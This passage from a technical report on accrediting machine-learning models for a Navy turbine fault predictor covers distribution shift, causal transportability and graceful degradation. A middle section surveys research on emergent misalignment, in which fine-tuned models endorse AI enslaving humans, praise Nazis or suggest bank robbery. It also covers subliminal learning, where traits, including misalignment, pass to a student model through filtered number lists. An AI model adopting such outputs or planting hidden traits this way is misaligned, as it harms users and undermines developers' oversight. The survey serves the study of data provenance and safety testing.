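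Most methods did well on artificially blurred or noisy copies of small photographs, which earlier researchers had often used as tests. They did worst on three datasets in which a misleading cue separates the groups, and at most one of the ten methods passed on each. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, thresholded confidence scored 0.05 and agreement scored −0.53, so agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes these failures. For example, in a collection of portraits where most blond people are women, models classify blond men as not blond with high confidence.

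These scores are also easier to achieve than what the Navy needs. A method that ranks twenty models perfectly helps to choose the best one, but that model may still miss half the failures.

### Carrying a conclusion across with a causal diagram

The methods so far treat the difference between missions as unknown, although engineers usually know something about its causes. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability uses that knowledge. An analyst draws a diagram of the variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then adds a square pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two missions. By leaving a variable without a square, the analyst assumes that it responds to its causes in the same way in both missions.

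A small diagram for the turbines has three variables: power setting, wear and vibration. Arrows run from power setting to wear and to vibration, and from wear to vibration. One square points at power setting, because ships and aircraft run their engines differently. Nothing else has a square, so at any given power setting wear and vibration behave alike in both missions. If wear determines the failure label and the model uses only power and vibration, its error rate at each power setting carries over as well:

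$$R_Q(f)=\sum_z R_P(f\mid z)\,Q(z),$$

where $z$ is the power setting. This is the same kind of weighted average that gave the desert squadron's error rate, and the Navy can take the weights from its unlabelled logs.

If we add a square pointing at vibration, to allow for the propeller shaft, the formula no longer follows, but the diagram shows that the Navy has to measure again how vibration depends on wear and power aboard ship. Readings from sound turbines are easy to label, because a newly overhauled turbine is almost certainly sound. Readings from worn turbines would still take time to collect. A square pointing at wear, to allow for salt, is harder to deal with, because the aircraft data contain no engines exposed to salt from which to learn how salt affects wear.

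Pearl and Bareinboim were mainly interested in the effects of actions. In their standard example, a trial in Los Angeles measures what a treatment does in each age group, and New York's population is older. Writing $do(x)$ for giving the treatment, $P^*$ for New York and $z$ for age, they obtain

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Suppose instead that $z$ is skill in a language, which reflects age but has no influence on the treatment. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, but people of the same age differ in skill between them, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. The recorded numbers could be identical in the two cases, so the analyst needs the diagram to decide whether to reweight.

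### What each method asks the authority to assume

An accrediting authority that accepts any of these predictions also accepts the assumption behind it.

| Method | Needed from the new mission | What the authority assumes | How it could fail at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the error | Unlabelled readings | Some single model works well in both missions | Shaft vibration looks like a worn bearing |
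| Accuracy on the line | Labels to test a few earlier models | The new model follows their line, in every group that matters | The new model learned a different shortcut |
| Reweighting by readings | Unlabelled readings | Each reading keeps its meaning and can occur in the old data | No aircraft readings include salt |
| Reweighting by failure rate | The new failure rate, or an estimate of it | Failing engines look the same in both missions | Corroded engines fail differently |
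| Thresholded confidence | Unlabelled readings | Low confidence becomes more common in step with errors | The model is confident about corroded engines |
| Disagreement between models | Unlabelled readings and a second model | The models disagree about as often as one of them errs | Both rely on the download schedule |
| Causal diagram | The new mix of the conditions that differ | The diagram leaves out no relevant difference | Nobody thought of the propeller shaft |

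The Navy's engineers can dispute the assumptions in a causal diagram one by one, because those assumptions are about engines. Thresholded confidence relies on an assumption about what happens inside a neural network, and few people could say whether it is plausible for ships. The Air Force could at least try the method in the experiment suggested earlier, which withholds the desert readings from training. It would estimate the desert error rate without the labels, then use the labels to check the estimate.

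A successful rehearsal supports using the method for the kinds of change rehearsed. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of familiar changes to correct another estimator, which is based on the fall in average confidence. They then applied it to the unfamiliar subgroups of living things. The correction reduced the estimator's typical error from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points, but thresholded confidence had a typical error of 10.2 points without any such correction.

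## How training data can change behaviour outside the intended task

The Navy's fault predictor can only output "failing" or "sound", so its error rate covers nearly everything it can do wrong. Suppose the Navy also wants a maintenance assistant that answers sailors' questions in plain English, and plans to train it on written repair advice from the Air Force's files. The Navy would start with a large language model that another organisation has already trained on vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of this advice. Sailors can ask the assistant anything, so the repair advice might affect answers that have nothing to do with turbines.

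In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked the resulting model for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Testing the model's knowledge of cars would not have revealed this change in its answers on other subjects.

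### Insecure code and harmful answers

The effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developers did not intend. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers were code without any comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.

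To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and discarded incoherent answers using a similar check. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

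The rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had selected their eight questions for showing interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to prevalence, although neither set is a sample of what users ask. Misaligned answers also became more common, even from models that had previously seemed unaffected, when Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the training data.

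### The same code, requested openly

In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but added context in which the user explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Models trained on this version did not misbehave in the same way, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers hypothesise that the apparent intent behind the answers makes the difference. In the first dataset, the assistant gives insecure code to a user who doesn't know it is insecure, whereas in the control it does what the user asked.

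A reviewer who read only the code would have found the two datasets identical. The stated purpose had an effect because it was part of every training example. A purpose written on a data card would not have this effect, because the card is not used in training.

Suppose an Air Force school keeps a file of deliberately wrong repair advice, and each request introduces the advice as an exercise in spotting mistakes. Training a model on the file may be harmless in that form. If the Navy deleted the introductions to save space, training on the file could have a quite different effect, even though the Air Force had approved every remaining word. Approval of such a dataset should therefore specify the complete examples, including the requests, and lapse if someone reformats them.

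Later results make the control less reassuring. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models (which anyone can download) in which models trained on openly requested insecure code were significantly more misaligned than the originals. In the paper's own experiments, misbehaviour rates did not distinguish models trained on the two versions of the data. An honest request may reduce the harm, but an authority shouldn't rely on one to prevent it.

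### Replications and explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models for it. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete and scored the results with another language model. Since any fine-tuning can do some damage, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 were significantly worse than their copies in both training runs, and three more were worse in one. The two that were worse in both runs were very large, each with more than 200 billion parameters.

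Insecure code seems to be a relatively weak trigger for misalignment. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice, though that training overlaps with test sentences about safety and harm. Wang and colleagues also found misalignment after training on incorrect answers in each of eight fields, from law to mathematics. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

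Some newer models may be less susceptible. Of the eight open-weight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the two most recent were the least affected, but the trend was not consistent across the rest. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, so part of the apparent misbehaviour may be due to lost ability.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model learned before fine-tuning. They found an internal feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, a model can easily fit examples of bad advice by acting like a bad character in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this with measurements showing that behaving badly in general is a more stable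 and efficient solution than behaving badly only on the topic of the training data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training prompts. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training prompt. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Putting the same training content in another format roughly halved the misalignment. They reject the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's character wholesale.

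This could help an authority, because it can calculate the distances before anyone fine-tunes the model. But Li and colleagues computed the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network. Predictions for single questions would be worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that similar information explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. Without such measurements, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original finding.

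### Amount of bad data and length of training

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but for code the threshold was 75 per cent. Below those shares, their test questions detected no misalignment, although the "bad character" feature was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad.

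If a model trained on a low share of harmful data passes its tests, that may only mean the testers asked the wrong questions. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. Mixing in harmless recipes could suppress open misbehaviour, but it reappeared when questions contained cues related to the poisonous recipes, and became more common as the share of those recipes rose. These studies do not establish a safe percentage. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) proposes thresholds, but its abstract describes the damage to task performance from 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data as dramatic, while its results section describes it as insignificant.

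The evidence is also mixed on whether misalignment grows gradually or suddenly during training. Betley and colleagues tested a model from Alibaba's Qwen family every 10 training steps. From about step 40, the probability it gave to misaligned answers rose steadily if the training code was insecure, and levelled off or fell if it was secure. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment mostly grew smoothly as the error on the training data fell. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, however, the largest model showed almost no effect for the first 8 of 40 steps (roughly 1,000 examples), then deteriorated sharply.

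A scoring cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) follows a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If typical scores fell steadily from 90 to 20, the count would stay near zero for most of the decline and then rise sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so a cutoff can't explain the sharp change in their run.

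If misalignment develops late, developers could stop training before it starts. Schreiber and Goldstein could do this in five of the seven affected runs on code while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task, but they could not do it in any of the runs on medical advice. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would work even for code. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a stopping point as "safe" if the difference from the twin was not statistically significant, so a small effect might remain.

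Repairing a model afterwards is similarly uncertain. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment by training the model further on 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a faster recovery, after 40 examples of good financial advice, but this recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

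Careful reviewers could at least have found the flawed code and the poisonous recipes. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, for which there is nothing of that kind to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
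3. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than it did before. The method can also transmit harmful traits. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of the version published in *Nature* that April, students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful output even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. (Betley and colleagues had earlier caused misalignment with number lists that still contained such numbers, including 666 and 911.)

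Nature Asia also reports that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model, such as GPT-4.1. A little algebra shows why this might be so. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the shared original, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student that starts from $\theta$ and takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output, under squared error, changes its parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

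$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whether the input concerns cats or numbers. A student with a different starting point has different derivatives, so the overlap between the two changes could be negative. This argument covers only one small step and does not show how large the effect is.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used many versions of Pythia, a small language model, to test whether subliminal learning depends on a shared model. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers did.

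| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting values | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models, in either direction, for three animals.

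The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt (the instruction placed before every conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent without that prompt, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when adjusting all the parameters of a Pythia model, so the word "artifact" in the earlier title is too strong.

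Training data can pass on skills as well as preferences, even when it is unrelated to them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

### What inspection of the content leaves open

A reviewer can find wrong advice by reading a dataset, but the experiments with number lists show that a dataset can pass that inspection and still change a model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. A reviewer could measure those frequencies, but this would help only a little, because nothing about them would suggest elephants or cats. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much individual examples contribute to misalignment, and argues that sorting data into benign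 and malign is too simple even when the bad examples are visible.

The Navy therefore needs to know where the data came from as well as what they contain. The data card described earlier has a place for synthetic additions, but if the data will be used to train a language model, the card should also name the model that wrote or reworded any entries, its version, and its instructions. The Navy could then fine-tune a different base model, which would probably weaken any hidden transfer.

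Knowing where the data came from isn't enough either, because a known source may have an unknown trait, even when people wrote the data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a public question-and-answer site. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones led to more. The assistant would still need testing on subjects other than repairs.

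### Relevance to a fault predictor

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuned language models, and it may have little bearing on a classifier trained from scratch on engine readings. Such a classifier has not learned any characters in earlier training that bad examples could bring out. It cannot recommend a crime, and it cannot acquire a teacher model's traits, because its data came from engines. For the Navy's original request, this objection is mostly right. The fault predictor may still make unexpected but ordinary errors on unfamiliar inputs, because its training data leave its behaviour there underspecified.

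The objection is weaker if the Navy adapts a large pretrained model, or if another model generated some of the readings or labels. The algebra above applies to any network trained by small steps of this kind. If the Air Force had used a trained predictor to label old records, and the Navy started its own model from the same initial parameters as that predictor, the conditions for hidden transfer would be met.

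The nearest experimental evidence is in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), which used a model that processes both text and images. The researchers fine-tuned it only on number lists, yet in 53 of 56 students the internal representation of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's topic. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4 per cent of the distance between pictures of the topic and pictures of comparable things, up from 0.8 per cent with a tenth as much data. The shift was about as large when the teacher was told to hate the topic. These are small changes in a system built around a language model, and Amjith and colleagues did not test whether it became worse at classifying pictures. But they show that training on text can alter how a model processes another kind of input, which matters if the Navy builds its fault predictor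 on a general-purpose model.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI, makes a similar distinction. As issued in December 2024, it concentrates on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to update it when test procedures for generative AI mature. For the systems the manual does cover, the data plan must define the "pedigree" and history of the training data. The manual would therefore require a provenance record for the fault predictor but not for the maintenance assistant, even though the assistant has the greater need for one.

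## Gradual decline and sudden failure

The Department of Defense wants testers to find out whether a model's performance degrades gracefully or suddenly breaks, but its guidebook defines neither.

Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, traces the idea of graceful degradation to engineers who wanted systems to lose as little performance as possible when some parts failed. In machine learning, Dymond uses the term to mean minimising the loss of performance as data move away from the training distribution. That is a reasonable aim for a developer, but an authority needs a definition it can test.

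Let $P(x)$ be the model's accuracy when some condition, such as relative humidity, has the value $x$. The decline is graceful over a range if, for every $x$ and every increase $h>0$ that stays within the range,

$$P(x)-P(x+h)\le Lh,$$

where $L$ is the steepest decline the user can tolerate. The range contains an abrupt break if, for some $x$ and some $h$ no larger than a stated width $w$,

$$P(x)-P(x+h)>D,$$

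where $D$ is a stated size of drop.

With $L=0.1$, $D=10$ and $w=5$, all in percentage points, a steady fall in accuracy from 97 to 95 per cent as humidity rises from 40 to 60 per cent is graceful. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent between 60 and 62 per cent humidity is a break. A steady loss of 0.3 points per point of humidity is neither, because it is too steep to be graceful but never lowers accuracy by more than 1.5 points over five points of humidity. No curve can be both graceful and a break as long as $Lw\le D$.

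### Axis, metric and tolerance

The same results can look gradual or sudden depending on the scale of the axis. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent as salt in the intake air rises from 0.01 to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre. On a linear chart from 0 to 10 milligrams, the fall looks sudden because it takes up less than 1 per cent of the width. On a logarithmic chart from 0.001 to 10, it takes up a quarter of the width and looks gradual. The Navy should therefore state $L$ and $w$ in units that matter to a ship, such as the change in salt over an hour's sailing. Stretching the axis can't remove a true jump, but the Navy can't distinguish a true jump from a very steep slope by testing at separate points.

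A pass mark can also turn a gradual decline into a sudden drop in the score, as the cutoff for misaligned answers did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that this can happen with any continuous score. For example, the fault predictor might give 60 hours' warning of a failure in dry air, and an hour less for each percentage point of humidity. If the Navy counts only warnings that come at least 24 hours ahead, the predictor's score will fall from 100 per cent to zero as humidity passes 36 per cent.

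The tolerance depends on the mission, since an Air Force workshop may accept a loss of 10 points that would be unacceptable in mid-ocean.

### What the curve leaves out

Brittleness is about how a model's output for one case responds to a small change in its input, whereas $P(x)$ is an average over many cases. A model can be brittle in every case and still have a smooth $P(x)$ if it fails at different points in different cases.

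A gradual decline in average performance is also not evidence of robustness, which the Department of Defense defines as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs or mission. A predictor that is always wrong about one rare type of turbine could still have a flat curve at 97 per cent. The Department warns that models tend to have poor worst cases unless developers train them to be robust.

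The curve also does not show whether anyone will notice the errors. Two predictors may both fall to 60 per cent accuracy, with one reporting low confidence in its wrong answers and the other reporting 99 per cent confidence. Dymond considers the overconfidence a bigger problem than the errors. One remedy is for a model to give a coarser answer when a precise one would be unreliable. For example, a disaster-response drone could report that land is flooded but not what kind of land it is.

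### A hundred thresholds

In a simple model of how cliffs arise, the predictor gets each of 100 test cases right until the condition $x$ passes that case's threshold $t_i$, and wrong after that. $P(x)$ is then the share of cases whose thresholds lie above $x$.

If the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100, one more case fails with each unit increase in $x$, and accuracy declines in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero. If every threshold is 50, accuracy stays at 100 per cent until $x$ reaches 50 and then drops to zero. Individual cases fail equally abruptly in both groups. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, about $40/s$ cases fail per unit increase in $x$ where the decline is steepest. That is about 4 cases when $s=10$ and 40 when $s=1$.

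So performance drops suddenly only when many cases fail for the same reason at about the same point. The predictor will probably fail at different points for turbines that differ in age, make and workload. But if it depends on one sensor that stops working above a certain humidity, it will fail for all of them at that humidity.

### Ten detections in a row

A mission may also require a model to be right several times in a row. Suppose a tracker locks onto an object in a video only after detecting it in ten successive frames. If the chance of detection in each frame is $p$ and detections are independent across frames, the chance of locking on is $p^{10}$.

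| Detection rate per frame | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |

A 15-point drop in detection lowers tracking by about 49 points. The derivative, $10p^9$, is close to 10 when $p$ is close to 1, so small losses in detection reduce tracking most when the detector is very good. A tester who set a tolerance for the detector alone could pass a component that makes the mission fail more than half the time.

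The frames are unlikely to be independent, though. If fog always hides the object for either all of a run of frames or none of it, a detection rate of 0.80 gives a tracking rate of 0.80. Designers can also choose a more forgiving rule. Even if frames were independent, a tracker that needs any five detections out of ten would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time at a detection rate of 0.80, and its success rate would fall steeply at detection rates near 0.5.

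### Emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models, which seem to acquire some abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. Here performance rises with model size instead of falling as conditions get harsher, but the question is again whether the model changes suddenly or the metric only makes it look that way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the metric is usually responsible. If a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are correct, scores can jump even though the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with model size.

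| Chance of each digit being right | All five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column barely moves at first and then shoots up, while the last falls by one digit at each step.

They tested this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models added pairs of four-digit numbers and multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers. When the researchers scored whole answers as right or wrong, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong characters, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger test set also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language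 models, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent.

Critics reply that some jumps remain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic, and questions the formula used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result would fall below the formula's cutoff for emergence, although the last step looks like a jump. The smoother metric is also debatable as a measure of arithmetic, since it treats 1,999 as nearly correct when the answer is 9,999, because only one digit is wrong.

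Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size. On four sets of exam questions and mathematics problems, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the two sets of exam questions, they repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). Both showed the threshold, although the Brier score had already been improving before it. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so by the definitions above this is a bend in the curve and not a break. Even a bend makes extrapolation unreliable, because the flat part of the curve gives no sign of what follows.

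Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, that sudden changes in performance can still appear under a different metric. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size had the same data and settings and differed only in their random starts. At many sizes, some learned to add the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest error on any digit. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size, although a series with one network at each size could jump from one group to the other.

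They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing language model. They randomly reset the last layers of 80 copies, then retrained the copies on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5 per cent questions, most copies failed to answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, the copies divided into two groups, and above 20 per cent all 80 succeeded. An average over the copies would hide this division. Similarly, if the Navy averages the curves of twenty predictors, a smooth decline may consist of twenty sudden failures at different humidities, and the ship will carry only one predictor.

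*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes that appeared at the same time on several continuous measures during training. The choice of metric can therefore explain many apparent jumps, but not all. For accreditation, it may not matter much whether the metric produced the jump. If a captain needs ten detections in a row, a sudden drop in how often that happens affects the mission, even if the detection rate declines more smoothly. The detection rate is then useful mainly for predicting where the drop will occur.

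### Handwritten digits under increasing noise

Most tests of shifted data compare a model's ordinary performance with its performance at one degree of shift, so they don't show how performance changes in between. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, measured performance as they added random noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps, up to a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using standard training and more than 20 methods, including VREx and Mixup, intended to help models cope with new conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the three best models for each method, chosen by their performance at a noise level of 0.32.

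| Training method and network | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| VREx, small network | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Mixup, ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

If a break means losing more than 20 points in one step of noise, every row except the small network with Mixup contains one, but no row loses more than 40 points in a step. The researchers picked the models that did best at 0.32, so the first column probably overstates performance a little, but that could hardly explain drops of 30 points.

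ResNet-50 is nearly 70 times as large as the small network. It did much better than the small network with standard training and much worse with the other two methods, so neither network size nor training method reliably predicts performance on its own. A mild test can also be misleading. With standard training, ResNet-50 scores 97.4 per cent on one, but two steps later it gets almost half the digits wrong.

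Testing only at the harsh end isn't safe either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits did well at the noise levels in between. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits, training on the largest rotations could make networks worse at the smallest ones. With photographs altered to look dimly lit, training on the darkest images reduced accuracy on the unaltered ones. The Navy shouldn't assume that a predictor that works in the tropics and in dry cold will work in between.

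Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a vast collection of captioned images. With a new final layer trained on clean digits, CLIP did as well on clean digits as networks trained from scratch. At the first level of added noise, one version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind those networks. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise was rare in CLIP's original training images. On rotated digits, the pretrained models did only slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch under mild shifts, and much better under strong ones. When a team adapts a model from an outside supplier, the way its performance declines may depend on training data the team has never seen.

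### Radar images from steeper angles

Radar images of military vehicles are a less artificial example. Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground from radar echoes, and a vehicle's image changes with the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s, contains such images of ten vehicles. In its standard test, developers train a model on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15, and modern networks score about 99 per cent. MSTAR's "extended operating conditions" include larger changes of angle.

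*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, compares published methods trained on three of the vehicles at 17 degrees. Their average accuracy was 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees but 76.32 per cent at 45. Accuracy barely fell over the first 13 degrees, so extending that trend in a straight line would have badly underestimated the loss over the next 15. One method scored 68.58 per cent at 30 degrees and 36.32 at 45, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Without tests between 30 and 45 degrees, we can't tell whether accuracy fell steadily or suddenly.

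High MSTAR scores also depend partly on the ground around the vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every image, and a modern network still reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that reducing a network's dependence on the background raised its accuracy at 30 degrees only from 96.4 to 98.4 per cent. Relying on the background may reduce accuracy only slightly while the surroundings stay the same.

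Shaya then used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles, with images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Every training set had the same number of images, so differences in accuracy came from the angles. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained at one angle and tested at the next one up or down.

| Trained at | Tested at | Accuracy at the training angle | Accuracy at the new angle | Points lost per degree |
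|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 87.8% | 71.0% | 1.1 |
| 45° | 30° | 89.2% | 71.9% | 1.2 |
| 30° | 15° | 87.8% | 58.5% | 2.0 |
| 15° | 30° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 2.2 |
| 60° | 45° | 82.8% | 49.8% | 2.2 |
| 45° | 60° | 89.2% | 41.6% | 3.2 |

The gap is 15 degrees in every row, but the largest loss is almost three times the smallest. With a tolerance of $L=2$, half of these changes would be acceptable. So a limit on the gap alone would be a poor rule for accreditation. Shaya suggests that shadows and echoes change fastest at steep angles, though the study didn't test this.

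Across all the training sets, accuracy averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Training on both sides of a missing angle barely helped. When tested at 45 degrees, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent, and those trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3 per cent.

Changing the scene lowered scores more than most changes of angle did. Networks trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 per cent in those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Training and testing them on the vehicle alone raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent. SARATR-X, a recent model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes and depended on the background even more. A change from soil to woodland has no intermediate steps, so $L$ has no meaning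 here unless someone describes the scene by a measurable quantity, such as the strength of the echoes from the ground.

In Shaya's last experiment, networks were trained on images of 30 vehicles at both 15 and 60 degrees and of the other ten at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, they correctly identified 9.0 per cent of images of those ten, compared with 22.4 per cent when no vehicle had training images at that angle. They mislabelled 89.5 per cent of the images as one of the other 30 vehicles, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. The networks seem to have learned that any image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30 vehicles they were trained on at that angle.

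The Navy could cause the same mistake by adding several thousand readings from newly overhauled ship turbines, all labelled healthy, to the aircraft data. A model could then learn to classify any reading that resembles a ship turbine's as healthy. It would appear highly accurate on healthy ship turbines, but it would miss failures with high confidence.

### Small changes in molecules

In chemistry, the abrupt change is often a real property of the molecules. An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potencies, contrary to chemists' expectation that similar molecules have similar effects. According to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand.

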